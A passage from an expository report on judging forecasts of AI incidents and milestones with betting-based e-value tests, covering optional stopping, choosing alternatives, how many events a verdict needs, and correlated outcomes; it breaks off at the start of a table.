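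People noticed that early stopping distorted results long before they had this remedy. Shafer recounts that Joseph Rhine's laboratory, in its experiments on extrasensory perception, stopped testing each subject when the success rate looked statistically significant, then combined the results. The mathematician Joseph Greenwood tried to correct for this in 1938 and coined the term "optional stopping".

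Ramdas and Wang show how much an ordinary test can depend on the plan for when to stop collecting data. In their example, someone receives the results of eight coin tosses and wants to know whether the coin favours heads. Seven of the tosses were heads, including the last five. If the experimenter had planned eight tosses, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme from a fair coin) is 0.035. If the plan was to stop after five heads in a row, it is 0.078. The recipient may be unable to find out which plan applied, and the experimenter may not have had one. A Skeptic who bets using 75% as the alternative probability of heads ends with $8.54 for each starting dollar under either plan.

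The analyst may also continue a test she had meant to end. If Skeptic has 11.6 after the 30th forecast, a different team that finds this promising can collect more forecasts and bet the 11.6 on them. Shafer calls this optional continuation and argues that it is legitimate as long as nobody adds new capital.

He also insists that Skeptic report his final capital, not the highest capital he reached on the way. If the bets in the example continue through seven more releases without incident, Skeptic's capital drops from 29.9 to 19.2. If the analyst had announced beforehand that she would reject at 20, for a 5% level, her rejection after the 38th forecast still stands, because Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20. Ramdas and Wang accept this use of the maximum. But she can no longer report 29.9 as the evidence, because Skeptic kept betting and lost part of it.

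### Choosing the alternative

An alternative of 8% worked well in this example, but Skeptic could not have known in advance that it would. The table shows how much money he would have had after the 38th forecast if he had chosen a different alternative.

| Skeptic's alternative | Capital after the 38th forecast |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 |
| 4% | 7.9 |
| 8% | 29.9 |
| 16% | 21.7 |
| Average over these four | 14.9 |
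| Learned from earlier outcomes | 3.3 |

To average, Skeptic divides his dollar into four accounts of 25 cents, bets with a different alternative in each, and never moves money between them. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, so the test remains valid. His total is always at least a quarter of what the best alternative would have earned with the full dollar. In the example it is half, which leaves him below 20.

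In the last row, Skeptic learns from the outcomes. He starts as if he had seen one event in 50 forecasts and adds each new result to the count, so his alternative is (1 + events so far)/(50 + forecasts so far). It starts at 2%, so he bets nothing at that point, and it has reached only 4.6% by the 38th forecast. He makes money, but his alternative rises too slowly after the first three incidents for him to profit much from the fourth.

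Learning the alternative from the data works better when data are plentiful. Ramdas and Wang simulated 500 observations with a true average of 0.3 and tested the claim that the average was 0. Bettors who learned the alternative or averaged over several did better than one who stuck to a wrong value of 0.1. In the long run, their capital grew as fast as if they had known the true average. When events are rare, gathering enough data may take decades, so a guess based on outside evidence, or an average over a few guesses, is likely to work better than learning.

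Learned bets can also come too late. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a test that monitors a prediction model for a change in performance and uses a histogram of past p-values to place its bets. After a change, the p-values are distinctive at first but then drift back towards their normal pattern, so the histogram's signal gradually weakens. Something similar could happen if AI forecasters underestimated incidents for a year and then corrected themselves, because a Skeptic who had learned from that year would bet heavily against forecasts that were now good.

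A real forecaster will not state 2% every time, so Skeptic needs a rule that gives him an alternative for any forecast. He can multiply the odds by four, which turns a forecast of 2% (odds of 1 to 49) into an alternative of about 7.5%, and a forecast of 60% into about 86%. Multiplying the probability by four would give more than 100% for any forecast above 25%.

### What a bad alternative costs

Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022) show in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* that Skeptic's expected factor is above 1 exactly when *q*, the probability he bets on, and the true probability are both above or both below the forecast *p*. If the forecast is between 1% and 8%, a Skeptic who bets on 8% when the truth is 1% can therefore expect to lose money, because he thinks the forecast is too low when it is too high.

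Skeptic can be right about the direction of Forecaster's error and still lose capital by overestimating its size. Suppose that Forecaster states 2%, the truth is 3% and Skeptic bets on 8%. Each forecast multiplies his capital by about 1.03 on average, but that average comes from rare runs with many incidents. In a long series, his capital shrinks by about 2% per forecast. If he keeps betting on 8%, his capital grows in the long run only if the true probability is above roughly 4.4%.

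If the forecaster's 2% is right, the chance that Skeptic ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, whether he bets on 8%, 90% or a random number, as long as he chooses it before the outcome is known. A poor alternative reduces the test's power, its ability to expose bad forecasts, but does not raise the false alarm rate above 5%.

### Bets against overstated risk

The same formula works for a Skeptic who thinks Forecaster is alarmist. If she states 2% and his alternative is 0.5%, he gains about 1.5% after each quiet month and loses three quarters of his capital after an incident. After 38 forecasts without an incident, he would have 1.8 times his starting capital. A Skeptic who bets on 8% can quadruple his capital in one round if an incident occurs. Evidence that a forecaster has understated a rare risk can therefore increase sharply after one incident, but evidence that she has overstated it can only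 build up slowly.

Skeptic might try to speed this up by betting on an alternative probability of 0. He would gain about 2% per quiet month, the most that a forecast of 2% allows, but a single incident would leave him with nothing, and he could not recover however bad the later forecasts were. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021, *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*) avoid this by keeping part of the capital out of each bet. In their software the reserve is large at first, when a learned strategy is least reliable, and shrinks as data accumulate.

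An analyst who doesn't know which way Forecaster errs can give Skeptic two accounts of 50 cents, one for each direction. In the example with four incidents, Skeptic would end with half of 29.9 plus almost nothing from the other account, which is less than 20. If people worry about understated risk, the analyst may therefore do better to state beforehand that the test covers only that error.

Forecaster may also state some probabilities too low and others too high. Suppose she states 1% for events that happen 5% of the time and 20% for equally many events that happen 16% of the time. Her average forecast matches the overall frequency, so a Skeptic who always buys, or always sells, the same number of tickets can expect to gain nothing. He can expect to gain if he buys tickets when she states 1% and sells them when she states 20%. Vovk and colleagues formalise such strategies, in which the stake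 depends on the stated probability, as tests of whether forecasts are "unbiased in the small".

### Forecasts of a date or a quantity

Many AI forecasts give probabilities for a series of dates, such as the probability that a model will have passed a certain test by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028, and so on. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that Forecaster gives to the event happening by date *t*. When the event happens, at date *Y*, the analyst calculates *Z* = *F*(*Y*), which statisticians call the probability integral transform. A *Z* of 0.1 means that Forecaster gave only a 10% chance of the event happening that early.

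If her forecasts are right, *Z* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, since 10% of events should come before her 10% date and half before her median. Skeptic bets that *Z* will fall in some parts of the range more often than others. He chooses a curve *f* that is never negative and has an area of 1 under it, and his capital is multiplied by *f*(*Z*). If her forecasts are right, the expected value of *f*(*Z*) is the area under the curve, which is 1, so *f*(*Z*) is again an e-value.

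Suppose Skeptic thinks that AI capabilities will arrive sooner than Forecaster expects. He can bet with *f*(*z*) = 2(1 − *z*), which almost doubles his money if an event comes very early and loses almost all of it if the event comes very late. If four successive questions give *Z* = 0.10, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.60, he multiplies his starting money by 1.8 × 1.4 × 1.9 × 0.8, or about 3.8.

Other curves detect other faults. If Forecaster's ranges are too narrow, too many outcomes land near 0 or 1, and if they are too wide, too many land in the middle. Arnold and colleagues bet with beta distributions, a family of curves that can take all these shapes, and choose the one that best fits the earlier values of *Z*. They also try a method that does not restrict the curve's shape but requires more decisions from the analyst. Their software makes no bets on the first ten outcomes, so that the fitted curve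 is stable. Skipping ten outcomes matters little for daily weather forecasts, but it could use up most of the record for forecasts of AI milestones.

Bets made during the year can also reveal errors that don't show up in the year's data as a whole. Arnold and colleagues describe a weather forecaster whose predictions are too high in the first half of a year and too low in the second. Her values of *Z* may look evenly spread at the end of the year, although she was wrong throughout. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026), which applies the test to inflation, treats a sustained rise in capital as useful information even while the capital remains below the threshold for rejection.

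Surveys often ask only for a few quantiles, such as the dates by which the respondent thinks an event has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of happening. The analyst then knows *F* at only those three dates and can only place *Z* between a lower and an upper limit. Arnold and colleagues let Skeptic win against such forecasts only if the lower limits are too high too often, or the upper limits too low too often. This keeps Forecaster from losing because of details she never stated.

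Date forecasts can mislead an analyst in a way that temperature and inflation forecasts do not, because she cannot calculate *Z* until the event has happened. If she tests ten date forecasts in 2028 using only the events that have happened by then, she will have selected the early ones, and even perfect forecasts will seem too late. She can avoid this by dividing each forecast into yearly questions. Suppose Forecaster gave a 10% chance of the event by the end of 2026 and 28% by the end of 2027. If it has not happened by the end of 2026, Forecaster's implied chance for 2027 is (0.28 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 20%, and Skeptic can bet against that. This way, years in which nothing happens also count. Skeptic must not use news that came out after Forecaster made the forecast, since she could not have used it either.

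### A betting version of the Hosmer-Lemeshow test

Medical researchers often check calibration with the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. It sorts forecasts into groups, usually ten, and compares the expected and observed numbers of events and non-events in each. It squares each gap, divides it by the expected number, and adds up the results. Like the reliability diagram, the test gives different results for different groupings. Henzi and colleagues applied it to predictions of credit card default for 30,000 cardholders in Taiwan. They tried 80 reasonable ways of grouping, and for one set of predictions the p-values ranged from 0 to 0.91, so a researcher could have gotten almost any result by choosing the grouping.

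Their betting version does not require the researcher to choose groups. It divides the data at random into two parts and uses one part to estimate how often events happen at each forecast level, assuming only that this frequency never falls as the forecast rises. Skeptic uses these estimates as his alternatives for the other part and multiplies the likelihood ratios as before. The test repeats this with several random divisions and averages the results. On the Taiwanese data, it gave clear evidence that the original statistical model's predictions were miscalibrated.

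Henzi and colleagues also simulated samples of 1,024 to 8,192 forecasts. When the forecasts were right, the ordinary test at a 5% level rejected them in 4.5% to 6.2% of cases, and the betting version in at most 1%. When the forecasts were wrong, the betting version rejected them less often than the ordinary test did. A Skeptic who knew the true probabilities did about as well as the ordinary test, which suggests that most of the lost power comes from having to estimate the alternative. This is discouraging for rare AI events, because in the example with 38 forecasts, half of the data would contain about two incidents, far too few to estimate the alternative.

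The version with random divisions also assumes that the cases are independent. A test that takes the forecasts in chronological order doesn't need that assumption, and it prevents the analyst from rearranging the cases until a learned strategy happens to win.

### What the test assumes

The claim under test is that each probability was right given the earlier forecasts and outcomes:

P(*Y*ₙ = 1 | *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, *Y*₁, …, *Y*ₙ₋₁) = *p*ₙ.

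The analyst makes no other assumptions about how incidents arise, so they need not be independent and the risk need not be stable. Suppose that attackers copy a successful method, so that an incident raises the risk for the next three releases to 10%. If a forecaster raises her probabilities to 10% for those releases, Skeptic cannot expect to profit by betting against her, even though the incidents come in clusters. If she keeps forecasting 2%, he can expect to profit by raising his own probability after every incident.

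Forecasts may even influence the events they predict. If a developer delays a release because Forecaster put the risk at 30%, the delay may prevent the incident. The right probability must therefore already account for the effect of stating it. The test can count against a forecaster whose warning worked, because it measures only whether events happen as often as she says.

The test is valid only if Skeptic fixes each stake before he can learn the outcome, the arbiter settles questions correctly, and the analyst includes every bet. Simply multiplying the factors also requires each forecast to settle before Forecaster states the next, so forecasts that overlap in time need a correction.

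A single outcome is enough to refute a forecast of exactly 0 or 1. If Forecaster gives an event no chance, tickets that bet on it are free, so Skeptic can buy as many as he likes and win an unlimited amount if it happens.

### When Skeptic knows more than Forecaster

A forecaster can be calibrated on average and still lose to a Skeptic with better information. The earlier forecaster stated 2% before each of 1,000 releases, and 20 of them led to a serious incident. A Skeptic who bets with the same alternative probability on every release cannot make money from this record, because the frequency was exactly 2%. But if he had used her colleague's probabilities, which were 11% for the 100 riskier releases and 1% for the rest, he would have turned $1 into more than $400,000.

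Whether the forecaster deserves to fail depends on what she claimed. If she claimed only that incidents follow 2% of releases, she was right. If she claimed that 2% was the best estimate for each release given everything known about it, Skeptic has refuted her. Shafer accepts this and says that the test measures forecasts "relative to the knowledge and skill of whoever is doing the testing".

The tests for dates and quantities raise the same issue. Arnold and colleagues give an example in which tomorrow's value varies around today's. Each day a forecaster blends the correct distribution with a copy shifted up or down based on a coin toss. Her values of *Z* are evenly spread over time because the upward and downward errors cancel out, so a Skeptic who looks only at past values of *Z* wins nothing. But a Skeptic who notices which way today's forecast leans can bet that the outcome will fall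 on the other side.

The analyst should therefore write down what Skeptic may know as well as how he bets. She can restrict him to the forecasts and past outcomes to test whether stated probabilities match frequencies. If she wants to know whether a regulator could have identified the dangerous releases in advance, she should let him use anything that was public at the time, such as a developer's safety tests. But he should not have private information that Forecaster lacked, such as what OpenAI's security team knew about the Medicare breach.

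## How many events a verdict needs

Skeptic may stop betting whenever he likes, but he can reject the forecasts only once he has won enough money. Before collecting any forecasts, an analyst should estimate how long that will take, because for some AI risks it will take centuries.

### From the growth rate to a number of forecasts

Suppose that Forecaster always states *p*, the true probability is *q*, and Skeptic knows *q* and bets on it. An event adds ln(*q*/*p*) to the logarithm of his capital, and a forecast without an event adds ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)), which is negative if *q* is above *p*. The growth rate is the average of these two changes, weighted by how often each occurs:

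*g* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

Ramdas and Wang call a bet's growth rate its "e-power". For this bet, it equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

If Forecaster states 1% and the truth is 5%, an event adds ln 5, or 1.609, and a quiet forecast subtracts 0.0412. The growth rate is then 0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.0412, or 0.0413. After *n* forecasts, the logarithm of Skeptic's capital is on average *n* × *g*. To reject at a false alarm level α he needs a capital of 1/α, so the number of forecasts is about

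*n* = ln(1/α)/*g*.

At α = 5% he needs a capital of 20, whose logarithm is 3.00, and 3.00/0.0413 gives about 73 forecasts.

Skeptic cannot get below this number with a better betting strategy. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that a test needs at least ln(1/α)/*g* observations on average if it keeps the false alarm rate at or below α and is certain to reject wrong forecasts eventually. The likelihood-ratio bet approaches this minimum as α shrinks. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and all follow the same distribution, as they do here if *p* and *q* never change.

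### Counting events instead of forecasts

When both probabilities are small, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q* and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the second term of the growth rate is close to −(*q* − *p*). Write *r* = *q*/*p* for the factor by which Forecaster understates the risk. Then

*g* ≈ *q* ln *r* − (*q* − *p*) = *q*(ln *r* − 1 + 1/*r*).

Since *n* forecasts contain *n* × *q* events on average, the number of events Skeptic needs is about

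ln(1/α)/(ln *r* − 1 + 1/*r*).

The formula no longer contains the stated probability, so as long as the risk is small, the number of events Skeptic needs depends only on how badly Forecaster understates it. At α = 5%, he needs about 42 events if the true risk is one and a half times the stated one, 16 if it is double, 7 if it is triple and 2 if it is ten times the stated one.

The stated probability still determines how long he waits for those events. The table gives the averages for α = 5%, calculated from the exact growth rate.

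| Stated probability | True probability | Forecasts needed | Events among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 766 | 15 |
| 1% | 5% | 73 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 10% | 21 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 739 | 3.7 |

Skeptic needs just under four events to detect a fivefold understatement of risk, whether Forecaster states a probability of 1% or 0.1%. At 0.1%, Skeptic needs ten times as many forecasts to see that many events.

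An analyst who tested 1% forecasts on four questions a year, the rate of the survey about OpenAI's risk levels, would need about five years to detect that the forecasts were too low if the true risk was 10%, 18 years if it was 5% and over 190 years if it was 2%. A regulator may care a great deal whether a risk is 1% or 2%, but scoring only forecasts of this kind is unlikely to reveal the difference.

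The number of forecasts needed grows with the logarithm of the capital required, so a much stricter standard of proof takes only moderately more forecasts. Lowering the false alarm level from 5% to 1% raises the required capital from 20 to 100, but increases the number of forecasts by only about half. Ramdas and Wang suggest borrowing the statistician Harold Jeffreys's rule of thumb for likelihood ratios, which counts a value above 10 as strong evidence. Requiring a capital of 10 instead of 20 would reduce the number of forecasts by less than a quarter.

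### Why a real Skeptic needs more

The table's averages assume a Skeptic who knows the true probability, and even he will usually need somewhat more forecasts than they show. His capital jumps when an event happens, so it tends to overshoot 20, and the excess is no use to him. If Forecaster states 1% and the truth is 10%, the overshoot raises the average from 21 forecasts to about 27.

Individual runs also vary widely around the average. In the same example, Skeptic rejects after two events if the second comes by the 18th forecast, which has a 55% chance of happening. If it comes later, he needs a third event by the 44th forecast. There is a 15% chance that he will still have no verdict at that point, even though he knows that the true risk is ten times the stated one.

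Skeptic needs more forecasts if he guesses the true probability wrong. Suppose Forecaster states 1% and the truth is 5%. If Skeptic bets on 2% or on 10%, he needs about 120 forecasts on average instead of 73. If he bets on 5% but the truth is only 2%, his growth rate is negative. Ramdas and Wang prove that in a long series of independent, identical bets, the chance that a bettor's capital is above any given threshold tends to 1 if his growth rate is positive and to 0 if it is negative.

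If Skeptic divides his dollar equally among four alternatives and one of them is right, the money on that one has to grow at most 80-fold for his total to reach 20 dollars. Growing 80-fold takes about 106 forecasts in the example, a reasonable number given that he doesn't have to know in advance which alternative is right.

He might also want a single test that will eventually catch any understatement, however slight. Agrawal and colleagues show that any such test sometimes needs more than ln(1/α)/*g* forecasts, by a factor that grows very slowly as the understatement gets smaller. All these figures assume that the events are separate. If one cause produces several of them together, they provide less evidence than the same number of separate events would.

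### When Forecaster overstates the risk

Even a Skeptic who bets that a rare event is impossible only multiplies his capital by 1/(1 − *p*) with each quiet forecast. After *n* forecasts without an event, his capital is therefore at most

(1 − *p*)^(−*n*).

A skeptic betting against Forecaster must multiply his starting money by 20 to reject her forecasts at the 5% level. That takes 59 forecasts of 5%, 299 of 1%, or 2,995 of 0.1%, all without a disaster. If Forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance each year and ten years pass without one, the skeptic has at most $1.11 for each dollar he started with. Critics may well say by then that she has overstated the risk, but they would need another 289 years without a disaster to show it at the 5% level.

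Forecasts with higher probabilities can also be impossible to refute when the event doesn't happen. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62% chance to a major AI-driven harm event by the end of 2050. If none happens, a Skeptic who bet against this forecast will have at most 1/(1 − 0.62), or 2.6 times his stake. Splitting the forecast into yearly questions doesn't help, since the yearly factors multiply to the same 2.6. A single question whose event doesn't happen can refute a forecast only if the forecast gave that event at least a 95% chance.

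If the event is possible but rarer than Forecaster says, Skeptic needs even longer. The next table compares overestimates and underestimates for a forecaster who always states 1%, again at α = 5% and with a Skeptic who knows the true probability.

| Size of the error | Forecasts needed if 1% is too low | Forecasts needed if 1% is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 766 | 1,937 |
| Fivefold | 73 | 623 |
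| Tenfold | 21 | 445 |
| The event never happens | – | 299 |

The larger the understatement, the faster Skeptic can expose it. To expose an overstatement, he needs at least 299 forecasts, even if the danger does not exist. Over a few decades, a forecaster who gives 1% to something that cannot happen is therefore almost safe from refutation, while one who gives 1% to something with a 10% chance probably is not.

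### The rule of three

Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial ends without a suspected side effect. They use the rule of three: if none of *n* patients had the side effect, the upper 95% limit for its probability is about 3/*n*. Likewise, after *n* forecasts with no event, Skeptic can reject a stated probability only if it is above about 3/*n*. Forecaster's probabilities must therefore add up to about three expected events before seeing none counts as a refutation. The 3 is ln(20), rounded, and applies to a 5% false alarm level. For another level α, it becomes ln(1/α). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula with an adjustable level for small early trials, where 5% may not be the right choice.

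A developer that has released 30 models without a serious incident can rule out a risk above about 10% per release, but not a risk of 5%. It has learned almost nothing about whether the risk is 1% or 0.1%.

The limit is easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators favour the rule for assigning frequencies to side effects not seen in trials, and that this can make those effects look more common than they are. In the example with 30 releases, 10% is the highest risk that fits the record, and the true risk may be far lower.

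The opposite mistake is to treat a record with no events as proof of safety. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that detected no events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Thoroughness matters at least as much for AI incidents, because some, like the Medicare breach, are discovered only months later.

### What one surprise proves

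If Forecaster gives an event a 0.1% probability, a winning bet on it pays 1,000 times the stake. If Skeptic bets two cents of his dollar on it and it happens, he has more than $20 and can reject her forecasts after that one event.

But Skeptic has to choose the event in advance. Suppose Forecaster's list contains 1,000 independent questions at 0.1% and Skeptic divides his dollar equally among them. If one of the events happens, his tenth of a cent on it becomes a dollar, so he only gets his money back. This is fair, since her forecasts implied that about one of the 1,000 would happen. With only 50 such questions, he could put two cents on each, and one event would leave him with $20. If her probabilities were right, the chance of at least one event on this shorter list would be only 4.9%.

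One surprise refutes a forecaster at the 5% level only if her forecasts together gave less than about a 5% chance of any such surprise, or if Skeptic had singled out that question in advance. Journalists who report that experts gave an event a one-in-a-thousand chance seldom mention how many other events the experts considered equally unlikely.

Shafer argues in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) that a researcher who obtains a p-value of 0.001 could have multiplied her money by 1,000 only if she had known the result when she bet, and he calls it cheating to pretend that she did. He suggests converting a p-value *P* into a capital of 1/√*P* − 1, though he admits that the choice of formula is arbitrary. This gives about 31 for a p-value of 0.001 and 3.5 for one of 0.05. The formula corrects for choosing the significance level after seeing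 the result but not for choosing the event, so the analyst must still calculate the p-value for the whole list.

When the forecast event is a catastrophe, even a valid refutation would come too late to help prevent it. The superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.01% chance, so a one-cent bet on it at those odds would become $100 if it happened.

### The price of being able to stop

An analyst who commits to a fixed number of forecasts can use an ordinary test, which often exposes bad forecasters more reliably than a Skeptic does. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives an example with 100 measurements that vary around a true mean of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 1. A standard test of the claim that the mean is 0 rejects it 91% of the time. A Skeptic who knows the true mean succeeds 79% of the time, and one who has to learn it from the data succeeds 47%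 of the time.

Other comparisons also find that tests that allow stopping at any time have less power than fixed tests. In *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), a fixed test with 2,676 observations has 95% power, while a test that allows stopping at any time has 73% if the analyst looks only once, at the end. In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) report 90% power for the fixed test and 44% for the anytime-valid test in one simulation. They also say that betting tests often need nearly twice as many observations to match a fixed test.

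The disadvantage can be much smaller when events are rare. Suppose Forecaster makes 100 independent forecasts of 1%. The ordinary exact test uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of events. If 1% is right, the chance of three or more events is 7.9%, which is above the allowed 5%, and the chance of four or more is 1.8%, so the analyst rejects at four or more. The table compares how often she would reject with how often Skeptic would reach 20 at some point during the same 100 forecasts.

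| True probability | Exact test after 100 forecasts | Skeptic bets on the true probability | Skeptic always bets on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 2% | 13% |
| 5% | 74% | 69% | 69% |
| 10% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

A Skeptic who always bets on 5% does almost as well as the exact test. He rejects the forecasts if two events come in the first seven, three in the first 47, four in the first 87, or five in all 100. If exactly four events happen and the last comes after the 87th forecast, the exact test may reject while Skeptic ends with about 12 dollars, too little to reject. But he can reject early when events come quickly. The exact test has only a small advantage because events come in whole numbers, which prevents it from using its full 5% allowance. If the forecasts are right, Skeptic's false alarm rate over the 100 forecasts is about 2%, slightly above the exact test's 1.8%.

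A Skeptic who knows that the true probability is 2% succeeds only 2% of the time, while one who wrongly bets on 5% succeeds 13% of the time. The bet on 2% has the best growth rate, but each event only doubles his money, so he needs at least five events to pass 20. The bet on 5% would lose money in a long series, but in a short one it gives him a better chance of passing 20 by luck. Henzi and Ziegel found the same effect in their simulations, where the correct alternative had less power than rougher guesses near the boundary between right and wrong forecasts. If the analyst knows that the record will be short, she should let Skeptic bet more aggressively.

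Koning and van Meer also show how to avoid the loss of power altogether if the analyst fixes the maximum number of forecasts in advance. At each point, she calculates the chance that the final test will reject, assuming the forecasts are right. Skeptic can bet so that his capital always equals that chance divided by its starting value. In the example, the chance starts at 1.8%. If three events occur in the first 40 forecasts, one more is enough for the test to reject, and the chance of at least one in the remaining 60 is 45%. Skeptic then has about 25 and can reject. He also rejects whenever the exact test does. If the true probability is 5%, his power is 76%, slightly above the exact test's 74%, and he can stop early.

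In this version, if the 100 forecasts end with three events or fewer and Skeptic has not rejected by then, he has nothing left and cannot continue. To calculate the chance of a final rejection, the analyst must also know at the start all 100 probabilities and how the outcomes depend on one another. A forecaster who revises her probabilities after every new model will not have stated most of them by then.

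Holmes and Walker use the same idea but reject once the predicted chance passes a threshold that they find by simulation. In their examples, the test matches the power of a fixed test with a maximum of about 2% more observations, and when the tested claim is false it often stops about 25% earlier on average. They applied it to a large trial of aspirin after strokes, where it would have reached a verdict after seven months, well before the trial ended. For AI forecasts, their method would suit a survey in which people answer a long list of questions on one day, but ordinary bets work better for an open-ended series.

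### Reporting a test that did not reject

If Skeptic's capital never reaches 20, the analyst should report that she did not reject the forecasts. She should also report the most capital Skeptic could have reached, which is what he would have had under the betting rule he fixed in advance if every question had settled in his favour. If that maximum is below 20, no outcome could have led to a rejection, and she should call the forecasts untested.

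Suppose Forecaster states a risk of 1% a year and ten years pass without an event. A report on a bet against overstatement would then read: "Not rejected. Final capital 1.11; largest possible capital 1.11." Skeptic won as much as possible, but that was far too little to show whether Forecaster had overstated the risk. If the report left out the largest possible capital, Forecaster's supporters could claim that her warnings had passed a ten-year test.

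If Skeptic tests for understated risk by betting on 5% in each of the ten years, his capital could reach 5^10, or almost ten million, but only if a disaster happened every year, which nobody expects. Shafer proposes that researchers also report the implied target, which is the capital a bettor could hope for if his alternative were true. For *n* forecasts it equals e^(*n* × *g*), which is only 1.5 in this example. Even if the true risk were 5%, Skeptic would have less than a 5% chance of reaching 20 within the ten years. Shafer expects editors to insist on seeing the target in every publication if betting tests become standard.

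Low final capital is informative only when the target was high. Suppose Forecaster makes 300 forecasts of 1% and two events happen. If Skeptic bets on 5%, his target is about $240,000, but he ends with about a hundredth of a cent. This record strongly favours 1% over 5%, though it doesn't show that 1% is right. If Skeptic had bet on 2%, his target would have been only $3.20, so the same 300 forecasts would have been a poor test of whether Forecaster had understated the risk by half.

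## When outcomes are correlated or overlap

The event counts so far assume that each event is separate. AI incidents often aren't, because one new model, one flaw in widely used software or one badly isolated test can produce several at once. Such a common cause makes several forecast events happen, or not happen, together. Its effect on a betting test depends on whether Forecaster knew the earlier outcomes when she stated the later probabilities.

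### When each outcome is known before the next forecast

Suppose ten questions all depend on one development that has a 10% chance of occurring, so either all ten events happen or none do. The questions settle one after another. Forecaster states 10% for the first, Skeptic bets as if the probability were 30%, and the event happens, which triples his capital. Forecaster now knows that the development has occurred and states 100% for the other nine. Skeptic can win nothing more from her, so he ends with three times his starting capital.

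If she ignores the first outcome and keeps stating 10%, Skeptic triples his capital nine more times and ends with 3¹⁰, or 59,049. She deserves to be rejected, because her last nine probabilities were badly wrong given what she knew.

Vovk and Wang (2022), in *Merging sequential e-values via martingales*, call payoffs sequential if each has an expected value of at most 1 whatever the earlier ones were. Skeptic may multiply sequential payoffs even if they depend on one another. Vovk and Wang prove that for any valid way of combining sequential payoffs, some strategy of staking a share of one's capital on each in turn does at least as well.

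### When the questions are open at the same time

Now suppose Forecaster answers all ten questions on 1 January and they all settle on 31 December. Her 10% forecast is right for each question, but she cannot use one outcome to revise another forecast. Skeptic again bets on 30%, so each event gives a factor of 3 and each non-event a factor of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

| Outcome | Chance | Product of the ten factors | Average of the ten factors |
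|---|---|---|---|
| All ten events happen | 10% | 59,049 | 3 |
| No event happens | 90% | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| Expected value | | about 5,905 | 1 |

If Skeptic multiplies the factors, the product exceeds 20 whenever the events happen. An analyst who thinks she is testing at the 5% level will therefore reject a correct forecaster 10% of the time. The product is not an e-value, because its expected value is 5,905 when the forecaster is correct, and an e-value's can be at most 1.

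The error can be far worse when Skeptic bets that Forecaster has overstated the risk. Suppose that 32 simultaneous questions share one cause, Forecaster correctly states 10% for each, and Skeptic bets on 1%. Each non-event multiplies Skeptic's capital by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, so 32 non-events multiply it by 1.1³², or about 21. In 90% of cases none of the events happens, and the analyst rejects a correct forecaster. A critic makes the same mistake if he counts 32 warnings about one breakthrough as 32 separate failures when the breakthrough doesn't come.

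Weaker connections also do damage. Take two questions with the same forecast *p* and the same alternative *q*, and let ρ be the correlation between their outcomes, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. If *p* is right for both, the expected product of the two factors is

1 + ρ(*q* − *p*)²/[*p*(1 − *p*)].

If two events each have a forecast of 10% and an alternative of 30%, and the forecasts are correct, the expected product of their likelihood ratios is 1 + 0.44ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes. This is above 1 for any positive correlation. If the correlation is negative, as when two developers compete for a contract that only one can win, the expected product is below 1, so multiplying the ratios is safe but makes the test weaker than it could be.

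An analyst may still multiply the factors for simultaneous questions if Forecaster has claimed that the events are independent. She is then testing both that claim and the probabilities, so she cannot tell from a rejection which was wrong.

### Averaging instead of multiplying

Skeptic can avoid the problem by splitting his dollar equally among the ten questions. His final capital is then the average of the ten factors. If Forecaster's probabilities are right, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, so the average does too, even when the outcomes depend on one another. In the example, Skeptic ends with either $3 or $0.78, and the analyst does not reject Forecaster's probabilities in either case.

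Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, prove that the average "essentially dominates" every other rule that treats all the bets alike and is valid under arbitrary dependence. This means that whenever such a rule gives a result above 1, the average is at least as large.

Their proof constructs a case in which any more generous rule would be unfair. Suppose a rule turns payoffs of 6 and 2 into 5, although their average is 4. Imagine two questions that have a one in four chance of paying 6 and 2, in random order, and otherwise both pay nothing. Each question's expected payoff is 4/4, or 1, so both bets are fair. But the rule gives 5 a quarter of the time, so its expected value is at least 1.25. That exceeds the limit of 1 for an e-value, so the rule's result is not an e-value.

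Skeptic may also use a weighted average, as long as he fixes the weights in advance. He could put more money on questions where he has stronger evidence against Forecaster.

This protection greatly weakens the test when the outcomes are independent. Suppose that Forecaster states 10% for each of 100 simultaneous, independent questions, the true probability is 30%, and Skeptic knows it. The product of Skeptic's factors would typically be about 4.7 million, but their average would be only about 1.4. Even if all 100 events happened, the average would be only 3.

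A $1 bet on a single event can return at most 1/*p* dollars, where *p* is the forecast probability, so it returns less than $20 if the forecast is above 5%. An analyst who averages the returns from one batch of such forecasts therefore can't reach the $20 needed to reject them as too low at the 5% level, even if every event happens.

Skeptic loses less if the questions come in batches. He can average within a batch and multiply across batches, which Vovk and Wang list as a valid way to merge sequential payoffs. Forecaster must know the results of one batch before she states probabilities for the next. Suppose she answers ten questions every January and always states 10% when the true probability is 30%. The table shows roughly how many years Skeptic needs to reach a capital of 20.

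| Skeptic's method | If the ten questions are independent | If they share one cause each year |
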